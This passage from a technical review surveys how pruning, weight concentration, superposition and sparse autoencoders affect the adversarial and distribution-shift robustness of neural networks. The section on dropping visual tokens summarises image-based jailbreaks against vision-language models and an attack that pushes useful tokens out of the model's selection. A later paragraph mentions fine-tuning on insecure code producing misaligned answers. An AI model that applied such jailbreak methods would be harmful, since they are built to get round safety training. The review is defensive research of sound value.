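- $h$ is the number of rows and columns in the table, and so the number of singular values.
- $k$ is the number of singular values that count as dominant.
- $\epsilon$ is the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside the dominant ones. A small $\epsilon$ means that compression to $k$ directions loses little.
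- $\beta$ is the spread among the dominant singular values. The smallest of them is $(1-\beta)$ times the largest.
- $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm.

To prove this, let $S$ be the sum of the singular values. The $k$ dominant ones add up to $(1-\epsilon)S$, and each is at least $(1-\beta)$ times the largest, so the largest is at most $(1-\epsilon)S / \big(k(1-\beta)\big)$. A standard inequality bounds $S$ by $\sqrt{h}$ times the Frobenius norm.

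For the layer with 100 equal singular values, the bound gives $\frac{10}{100} \times 10 = 1$, which is exact. For the layer with two equal singular values, it gives $\frac{10}{2} \times 10 = 50$, about seven times the true value of 7.07. The gap comes from the second step of the proof, which allows the singular values to sum to 100 when they actually sum to 14.1.

A higher upper bound doesn't prove that the largest singular value has risen. Barsbey and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound:

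$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}} \; \|W\|_F \;\le\; \|W\|_2$$

This gives exactly 1 and 7.07 for the same two layers. For a table of this size, it is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 10%, so it applies to layers that engineers could compress with almost no loss.

Both bounds are proportional to the Frobenius norm, so a training method that concentrates the weights but also shrinks them can leave the largest singular value unchanged or reduce it. Barsbey and colleagues saw signs of this with a standard penalty that does both. In one image classifier, weak penalties slightly improved robustness, while stronger ones reduced it.

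A similar bound has been proved for layers that can be reduced to a few neurons. It covers attacks that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. Such an attack can move a neuron's output by at most that amount times the sum of the neuron's absolute weights. If the total weight stays the same, concentrating it in fewer neurons tends to raise the largest of these sums.

Extending the bounds to a whole network is harder, because multiplying the layers' largest stretches assumes that the strongest output direction of each layer feeds the most sensitive input direction of the next. Barsbey and colleagues correct for how well these directions line up. In networks with two hidden layers, their bound correlated at 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack. It was also about ten times too high, so it can help rank networks but not predict how much damage an attack will do.

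### What happened when researchers concentrated the weights

In the first experiment, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with 400 hidden neurons on handwritten digits and penalized the sum of their singular values, which favors a few large ones. They held the total amount of weight fixed by rescaling the hidden layer's weights after every training step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. The penalized networks tolerated more compression but were much less accurate under attack. The attacks lined up more closely with the strongest directions, and the change they caused inside the network grew relative to the image's own signal. These results are good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

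In a similar network trained on small photographs, attacks on the ordinary version used all 20 of the strongest directions, while attacks on the compressible version focused on a few. An attack that used only the network's output scores, not its weights, also found these directions, but it took about 200 steps, compared with about six for an attack with full access.

Barsbey and colleagues then tested larger networks, including ResNet18, VGG16, a wide ResNet and several transformers. They made whole neurons or filters dispensable with group lasso, which penalizes the size of each neuron's set of weights, and concentrated the singular values by building layers from two thin matrices. Their main attack was AutoPGD, a step-by-step method. For networks without full adversarial training, they limited it to 2/255 per pixel because larger attacks left almost no accuracy to compare. For example,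 one ordinarily trained vision transformer scored 11.1% at that limit and 0.2% at 4/255.

The clearest numbers come from two pretrained transformers that they trained further with group lasso. ViT classified the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Swin read house numbers:

| Strength of the penalty | ViT, ordinary images | ViT, attacked images | Swin, ordinary images | Swin, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
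| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Swin lost 30 points under attack but only 1.4 points on ordinary images, so a general decline in performance can't explain the drop under attack. With the weakest penalty in the table, each model lost less than 3 points under attack. The training that made neurons dispensable had made these models vulnerable before anyone removed any neurons.

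The pattern held for four other attack methods and carried over to new tasks. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to be compressible on 100 classes, then froze it and fitted a new output layer for ten other classes. The new classifier was also vulnerable. They found the same effect in CLIP after further training with a sparsity penalty.

### Adversarial training, pruning and universal attacks

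Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, is the usual defense. It raised robustness overall, but more compressible networks remained less robust than others trained the same way. These tests used the full limit of 8/255 per pixel.

Barsbey and colleagues compared an adversarially trained ResNet18 with a version also trained to be compressible. The compressible version never matched the unpruned ordinary network, on either clean or attacked images. But as they removed more filters, the ordinary network deteriorated and the compressible one held up considerably better. Someone who needs a heavily pruned network may therefore prefer the compressible version.

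Training after pruning did not solve the problem. When an ordinary adversarially trained network was pruned and then trained further, its robustness fell much faster than its clean accuracy as the amount of pruning increased, even when the further training included attacked images.

Concentrated weights also made universal adversarial examples, which apply one fixed change to many different images, more effective. Strong directions in the weights are the same for every image, so a single change can exploit them across images. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by increasing the total amount of weight without concentrating it. The networks became easier to attack one image at a time, but not with universal changes. Training against universal attacks made the dominant neurons more equal in size.

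These results support a causal link between concentrated weights and adversarial vulnerability, though most of the tests used 32-by-32-pixel images. They don't establish the same link for natural shifts. Interference between overlapping features is another source of vulnerability.

### Why deleting scattered weights can help

Guo and colleagues reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion in 2018. They pruned individual weights from image classifiers in several rounds, retraining after each, and found that robustness rose until the networks became too sparse. In another experiment, they penalized neuron activity to leave more neurons silent on each image. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits after an attack that changed every pixel in one step:

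| Network | Silent neurons | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45% | 98.2% | 28.6% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 76% | 98.3% | 39.9% |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95% | 98.0% | 21.0% |
| LeNet-5 | 51% | 99.1% | 73.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.1% | 67.4% |

As with pruning, the limit varied between networks, and 95% was too much for one while 97.5% still helped the other. Ordinary accuracy barely indicated when a network had passed its limit. The networks were small and most of the attacks were simple, so the results are better evidence for the overall pattern than for how strong it is in modern models.

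The two findings are consistent if we distinguish sparsity within a neuron from concentration across neurons. Suppose a neuron's weights have a Euclidean length of 1. If they are spread equally over 100 inputs, each weight is 0.1 and their absolute values add up to 10. If they are spread equally over only four inputs, each weight is 0.5 and the sum is 2. Changing each pixel by 0.03 can move the neuron's output by 0.3 in the first case but only 0.06 in the second. Deleting scattered weights can therefore protect against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount.

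An attack with a limit on its total length can move both neurons equally far, so the same change gives no protection against it. This may explain a mixed result for a LeNet-300-100 with 98.2% of its weights removed. Its accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 26.6% to 38.2%, but the average length of the input change needed to fool it fell from 1.39 to 1.11. Barsbey and colleagues similarly found that a penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few neurons, but not the harm from concentrating it in a few singular values.

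Guo and colleagues also prove that randomly deleting weights lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant. Real pruning doesn't delete weights at random, and retraining can enlarge those that remain, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a pruned network will be more robust.

Very heavy pruning can undo the benefit because it sets entire rows and columns of the weight matrix to zero. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains the damage using the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A row or column of zeros in a square matrix makes the smallest singular value zero and the condition number infinite.

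They trained a wide ResNet on attacked CIFAR-10 images, with and without an extra penalty intended to control the condition number. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was:

| Weights removed | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| 95% | 45.6% | 53.5% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the harm from going from 90% to 95%. But it acts on the Frobenius norm of each layer, so the gain may come from smaller weights instead of a lower condition number. A layer can also have a high condition number when its largest singular value is small. For example, a layer with 99 singular values of 1 and one of 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000, but it can't amplify any change.

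Feng and colleagues' evidence that moderate pruning improves robustness is weaker. With their own method, accuracy under attack rose from 68.7% without pruning to 72.8% with 90% of the weights removed, while two other pruning methods lost accuracy. But in their main comparison, accuracy was only 57.6% for the same architecture, amount of pruning and type of attack.

### Defenses for networks that engineers will prune

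Barsbey and colleagues propose pruning a layer more heavily when its weights are more concentrated. They set the same target in every layer for $\epsilon$, the share of the weight that pruning may discard. A layer with a few dominant filters then loses many of the others, while a layer that spreads its weight evenly loses few. Removing the same percentage of filters from every layer can turn the evenly weighted layers into bottlenecks.

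The second measure penalized differences in size among the largest 5% of filters in each layer. This lowers $\beta$ without making the layer less compressible. In the earlier example, the layer with two singular values of 7.07 is safer than the layer with values of 9.90 and 1.41, although both compress equally well. Together, the two measures improved accuracy after pruning on both clean and attacked inputs. Penalizing alignment between the strong directions of neighboring layers also improved robustness, but it needs more computation.

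Two existing methods for robust pruning also keep the largest possible stretch low, although they weren't designed to. One of them doesn't use adversarial training, so such training can't be the only reason the stretch stays low. Barsbey and colleagues doubt that any of these measures can remove the danger completely. They suggest combining moderate pruning with other kinds of compression, such as quantization.

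### Dropping parts of the image

Attackers have another target when a vision-language model is compressed by dropping image patches instead of weights, as in the earlier tests of CLIP. The model turns each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers that it processes alongside the words of the prompt. To save computation, many systems rank these tokens by the attention they receive from the text and drop the lowest-ranked ones. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether dropping tokens makes a model less robust.

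*Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that even random noise harmed models that dropped tokens more. The noise changed how the models ranked the tokens, so they discarded image patches they needed. When the researchers forced a model to use the ranking from the clean image, it recovered most of the lost performance, even with the noise still present.

They then designed an attack on the ranking itself. It alters unimportant patches to make them look important, which pushes the useful patches out. The changes were at most 32/255 per pixel. For the model LLaVA on a test of recognizing objects, with a separate attack for each row, accuracy was:

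| Visual tokens kept | Clean images | Attacked images | Same attacked images, all tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 60.5% | 90.0% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 47.6% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 15.9% | 96.5% |

Across three models, the attack reduced scores by an average of 57% when the models dropped tokens, but by only 8% on the same images when they kept all tokens. A safety test that runs the model without dropping tokens would therefore miss most of the loss. A version of the attack built on one model also worked on others, although it needed a conspicuous border covering about 30% of the image patches.

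Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, studied jailbreaks that use images to try to get a model to help with a harmful request. They suspected that visual tokens with little connection to the text disrupt the model's safety training, so they dropped those tokens in the middle layers. In Qwen-2.5-VL, the average refusal rate rose from 20.4% to 33.7%, and the share of harmless responses from 40.0% to 50.1%.

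The effect depended on which tokens were dropped. Dropping those most closely connected to the text made the model less safe, and dropping random ones gave intermediate results. The method also reduced the model's score for reading text in images from 861 to 753, while its score on a general test barely changed. Some of the increase in harmless responses could therefore come from the model failing to read harmful instructions, which the study did not test separately.

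The studies differ mainly in whether the attacker targeted the selection of tokens. Zhang and colleagues targeted it directly. Gu and colleagues used jailbreaks that did not, along with altered images optimized for an earlier Qwen model. On those images, dropping tokens raised the refusal rate from 90–93% to 97–99%. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks designed for a model with all its tokens were often weaker when the model dropped some. Under one such attack, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in images was 13.1% with every token and 19.6% with a fifth of them.

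Dropping tokens can thus make a model more robust to attacks that ignore the compression but more vulnerable to attacks that target it. Gu and colleagues' method also ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the text, so an attack that manipulates this attention might make it discard the wrong ones. Dropping tokens later may offer some protection, because by the middle layers the text tokens already contain information from the image. Testing this would require designing an attack for their selection rule and measuring its success by refusals.

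## When separating overlapping features improves robustness

Unlike copies, backups and alternative cues, features that share directions in superposition can't replace one another if one fails, and attackers can exploit the interference between them. Removing this kind of overlap therefore seems more likely to improve a network's robustness than removing any other kind.

### How one feature disturbs another

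A network reads a feature by measuring how far a layer's activations extend along that feature's direction. Suppose a layer stores features with strengths $a_i$ along directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, each of length 1. The reading of feature $j$ is

$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The second term is the interference. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. If three features point 120 degrees apart, each product $\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i$ is $\cos 120° = -0.5$. Raising one feature by 1 then raises its own reading by 1 and lowers each of the other two readings by 0.5.

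This is a problem if later layers depend on how strong each feature is, but not if the network only has to pick the strongest of the three. Each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total strength of all three, so the readings are always in the same order as the strengths.

Uneven overlap is more dangerous. Suppose a classifier stores four features in two dimensions, with "zebra" opposite "toaster" and, at right angles to them, "horse" opposite "fire engine". The zebra reading is then the evidence for a zebra minus the evidence for a toaster:

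| | Zebra | Toaster | Horse | Fire engine | Zebra reading | Horse reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| After the attack | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The attacker changed each number by only 0.03. There is still more evidence for a zebra than for a horse, but the network now answers "horse". Half of the attack's effect came from changing the numbers for toasters and fire engines, which are irrelevant to choosing between a zebra and a horse. If the network had four dimensions, each reading would equal the evidence, and the answer would still be "zebra".

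### Why networks accept the interference

The idea that superposition causes this weakness goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often each feature was absent. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

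Interference does little harm when features rarely occur together, and the network can filter out small readings by treating anything below a threshold as zero. An attacker can get past this filter by raising many features slightly at once. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with the stripe feature by 0.1, and the network ignores stripe readings below 0.2. Any one of the 50 at full strength produces a stripe reading of only 0.1, which the filter removes. But if an attacker raises the stripe feature and all 50 others by 0.06, the stripe reading is $0.06 + 50 \times 0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.36$, which is above the threshold. Without overlap, the reading would be 0.06 and the filter would remove it.

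Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability in the original toy models more than tripled as superposition formed, under attacks with a tenth of the average input's norm.

### Predicting attacks from the arrangement of features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a task with an exact rule. Each input is a list of numbers, each number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network passes this list through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the rule is exact, the researchers could recompute the right answer after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the right answer.

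They first worked out the best possible attack. Let $W$ be the table of weights that maps the input into the narrow layer, and let $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$ be the directions along which the network reads classes A and B. A change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the input raises B's lead over A by $(\mathbf{w}_B - \mathbf{w}_A) \cdot W\boldsymbol{\delta}$. Among all changes of a given length, the most effective one is therefore

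$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto W^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_B - \mathbf{w}_A)$$

The trained networks represented the evidence for each class in the narrow layer along roughly the same direction they used to read that class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for an unrelated class in proportion to how much that class's direction overlaps with $\mathbf{w}_B - \mathbf{w}_A$, as with the toaster and the fire engine.

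A standard step-by-step method found attacks close to this prediction. Their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. However, the attack method follows the network's gradient, and in a linear network like this one the predicted direction is essentially that gradient, so close agreement was likely whether or not the features overlap.

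Better evidence comes from changing the amount of overlap. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With more classes per dimension, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
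| Layer with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that can't explain the whole drop. A network with ten classes in five dimensions scored 87.2%, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions scored 11.1%.

The arrangement of features may also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. If two networks store their features in the same pattern, the best attack is the same for both, even if one pattern is a rotated version of the other. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the patterns were by changing the training data. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks with different random starting points learned different patterns, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbors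 tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same pattern and 98% transferred. An ensemble of networks that share a pattern would therefore offer little protection against these attacks.

### Less overlap without much more robustness

The researchers then trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built from attention layers, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They put a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as the overlap between the classes predicted. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range:

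| Dimensions for ten classes | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Corrupted images | Match between attack and overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 |

Widening the layer removed most of the link between attacks and overlap, but it barely made the networks harder to attack. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on attacked images and by more than 31 points on ordinary images, so the ratio of attacked to ordinary accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

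Stevinson and colleagues take the flat column as a sign that vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. Reducing overlap may also not be enough to prevent it, since these networks stayed vulnerable after most of the overlap in their last layer had gone. Features can still overlap in the twelve earlier layers, and networks have other weaknesses. The researchers therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, because an attack will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

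The results on corrupted images, a test of distribution shift, support the same conclusion. Accuracy on them was 87% of ordinary accuracy with either two or ten dimensions. Effective robustness, measured as this ratio, therefore stayed the same even though the overlap fell greatly.

Weight decay, a common training setting, can crowd features even in a wide layer, with much the same effect as narrowing the layer. In vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, stronger weight decay concentrated most of the variation in 6 dimensions, down from 29, and the match between attacks and overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

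### Does training against attacks reduce overlap?

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. It did in the toy models in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), which squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training lowered the number of features stored. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much as in the adversarially trained one.

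Vulnerability depended on the pattern of overlap as well as the amount. It dipped when features formed opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then overlaps with only one other, leaving an attacker fewer small changes to combine. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of toy model to find out which features disappear. Elimadi strengthened 30 of the 100 features by multiplying their values by 6 and weakened the other 70 by multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training reduced overlap by discarding information. It removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

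The design made this result very likely. Each attack was a tenth as long as the average input, whose length depended mostly on the strong features. By a rough calculation, the attacks had a length of about 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature, so the network gained little from keeping it. Elimadi also chose a range of sparsity levels in which adversarial training consistently removed more features than ordinary training.

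Even so, the mechanism is plausible. A faint feature can be easy to attack and still help on unusual data. If adversarial training removes such features from real networks, it could make the networks harder to attack but worse under distribution shift. That would fit the earlier finding that the two kinds of robustness often diverge.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. Using a sparse autoencoder, they calculated each feature's share $p_i$ of a layer's total activation. The effective number of features is

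$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features count as 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activation and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the researchers' measure of superposition. In toy models where they knew the true features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the reference values.

Adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features on tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with one hidden layer of 8 neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 neurons gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the deep layers vanished when the network was a quarter as wide.

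Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features to resist attacks, while a network without it has to drop some. This account doesn't explain some patterns in their data, such as networks in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

Gorton and Lewis saw the opposite trend in the same architecture, ResNet18, when it was trained on ImageNet. They had no direct measure of superposition there, so they used a sparse autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activations as a proxy. The error was lower in more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. Spare capacity could explain the difference between the two trends, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

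However, the two studies measured different things, and neither measured the angles between features in these networks. The effective number of features depends on how evenly activity spreads across the autoencoder's features, so it can rise without any increase in harmful interference. Reconstruction error can fall because the activations have become simpler, without any reduction in overlap. These studies show adversarial training reducing overlap itself only in the toy models.

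### Features with one meaning each

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether monosemantic features are more robust in other ways. They trained a ResNet-18 on unlabeled images, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to its features using labeled images. To get monosemantic features, they either prevented the network's outputs from being negative during training or passed the finished network's outputs through a sparse autoencoder. They then replaced a share of the probe's training labels with random wrong ones. On ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the probes' accuracy was:

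| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

Non-negative training gained 13.7 points with 90% wrong labels and lost almost nothing with clean labels. On CIFAR-100, it gained 9.2 points with 90% wrong labels but lost 1.7 with clean ones.

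A task with 90% wrong labels is still learnable because the correct label remains the most common one in each class. It appears on 10% of the class's images, while each of the 99 wrong labels appears on only about 0.9%. A probe does well if it learns the most common label and doesn't memorize the rest. Monosemantic features seem to help with this. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network further on a small labeled dataset, the monosemantic version had lower accuracy on the training images but higher accuracy on new ones.

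Wrong labels are not a distribution shift, however, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. In the more relevant tests, the probes were trained on clean images and tested on altered ones. Both kinds of monosemantic features improved accuracy on images with added random noise, and the gains were larger for stronger noise. They also helped under real-world shifts. These results are the most direct evidence that separating features improves robustness to distribution shift, though they come from one small architecture.

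These results don't show that less overlap caused the gains. Both methods also make the activations sparse, which can limit overfitting by itself. And a layer can become monosemantic if its features rotate to line up with its neurons, without any change in the angles between the features.

The advantage has not carried over well to language models. Shi and colleagues describe work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who compared probes on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression in four settings: small datasets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted data. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets but worse on average in all four settings. The models and tasks were different, so this was not an exact replication, but it counts against a general rule that monosemantic features are more robust.

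### Removing a misleading cue

Separated features also let people delete a cue that they know will mislead the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from text. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 67 features that affected the classifier in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A person read descriptions of these features and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession.

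On balanced data, where gender no longer helped, accuracy on the worst group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off the same number of features at random left it at 24.4%. In a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, worst-group accuracy rose from 18.2% to 50.0%. Removing features therefore produced a large gain under distribution shift, but someone had to know which cue was misleading. The autoencoder made the features easier to handle separately but did not change their overlap inside the language model.

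Overlap can cause trouble during fine-tuning too, because strengthening one feature also strengthens others that point in similar directions. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) proposed that this is one reason training a language model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. When they removed the half of a training set whose features lay closest to toxic ones, the number of misaligned answers from Gemma-2-2B fell from 87 to 57, a larger improvement than removing the same number of examples at random. Using a language model to judge which examples to remove worked about equally well, so measuring the overlap gave no clear practical advantage.

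### More room or fewer features

A network can reduce interference by giving its features more dimensions or by storing fewer of them. These two changes have opposite implications for compression. For $k$ features of equal length in $m$ dimensions, with $k$ larger than $m$, a standard inequality sets a minimum for the average squared overlap between pairs:

$$\text{average of } (\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{k-m}{m(k-1)}$$

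For three features in two dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap is 1/4, the square of the −0.5 in the triangle. For 1,000 features in 500 dimensions, the typical overlap (the square root of that average) is at least 0.032. Halving the layer to 250 dimensions while keeping all 1,000 features raises that minimum to 0.055.

Removing neurons or using low-rank approximation leaves fewer dimensions for features, so it can increase superposition. This adds to the danger from concentrated weights. The network can avoid the increase only by also dropping features, and it may then lose weakly relevant ones that would help under a shift. Deleting scattered weights leaves the number of dimensions unchanged, so it does not force features closer together in the same way.

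Redundant copies of features also take up space in a network. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered the effective number of features by up to 50%, with the largest drops in narrow networks. They suggest that dropout makes a network spread each feature over several neurons, which leaves less space for other features. If so, protecting a narrow network against the loss of neurons reduces the variety of features it can represent. Removing duplicates could free some of that space, but the network would need further training to fill it with useful features.

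The experiments that most clearly reduced overlap also changed something else. Stevinson and colleagues added dimensions, which increased the network's capacity, and Elimadi's networks lost features. According to Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test by splitting neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. Accuracy improved most where neurons had been handling many features at once. But splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well, and the reported gains were in accuracy rather than robustness.

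In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether reducing feature overlap improves robustness in practice, because none of the experiments they review did so while keeping the network's capacity fixed and preserving its task performance. Until one does, the safest way to reduce interference is to use a wider layer, the opposite of compression.

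## Networks simplified so that people can understand them

Researchers can train a simpler network or simplify their description of an existing one. A simpler network computes its answers differently, so it may also behave differently on unusual inputs. Simplifying the description doesn't change the network, so it can't make the network more fragile, but the description can leave out parts that matter on data the researchers didn't examine.

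### Training a transformer with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the share they kept from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

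Unlike ordinary pruning, this method restricts the network while it learns. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over several neurons or using more neurons than the concept needs, so it should learn few duplicate features. Researchers can also widen the layers without adding nonzero weights, which gives the network more neurons for its features.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other part fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records its type,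 and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Ablating only the circuit instead, and leaving everything else working, sharply reduced performance. If these models have backups for their circuits, the backups don't fully replace them.

For a fixed total number of weights, sparser models were worse at predicting code. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they conclude that the method can't produce an interpretable model as capable as the leading ones.

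The researchers therefore also trained sparse models to imitate an existing dense model. "Bridges" translate the activations of one model into those of the other at many points. Training rewards computations that switch between the models partway through and still give the dense model's predictions. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect.

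### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand single weights without first choosing a task. They removed one weight, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the places were mostly near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

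To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. They accepted the rule only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovered at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would recover all of the lost performance without explaining when the weight matters.

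| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. On the strictest test, the share of interpretable weights was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other, although more than 90% of the sparse model's nonzero weights failed. All the samples for a given model came from the same kind of text, so even the strictest test doesn't show that a rule holds under distribution shift.

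The sparse models also had many more weights whose individual removal noticeably raised the prediction error. They may therefore tolerate the loss of a random nonzero weight less well than dense models, though the study did not compare the models after removing many weights at once.

### Are weight-sparse models more fragile?

No published study appears to compare weight-sparse and dense transformers on shifted data. The closest evidence is an attack Gao and colleagues designed after studying a circuit that counts brackets in Python lists. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the preceding text, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough.

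The sparse circuit relies on an average, which is easy to distort. The researchers predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a simple list with two brackets, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close it with only one. Both attacks worked. The long lists also worked on dense models of similar capability, so sparsity did not cause this weakness, although the sparse circuit made it easier to find.

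Earlier results give reasons to expect either answer. Deleting scattered weights made some image classifiers harder to attack, and wider layers reduce interference. But training under a strict limit on connections also favors dropping weakly relevant features, which could hurt performance under distribution shift. Gao and colleagues released their sparse models, so other researchers could pair one with a dense model that performs equally well on ordinary code, then compare the two on unfamiliar code.

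### Describing activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$ into a longer list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

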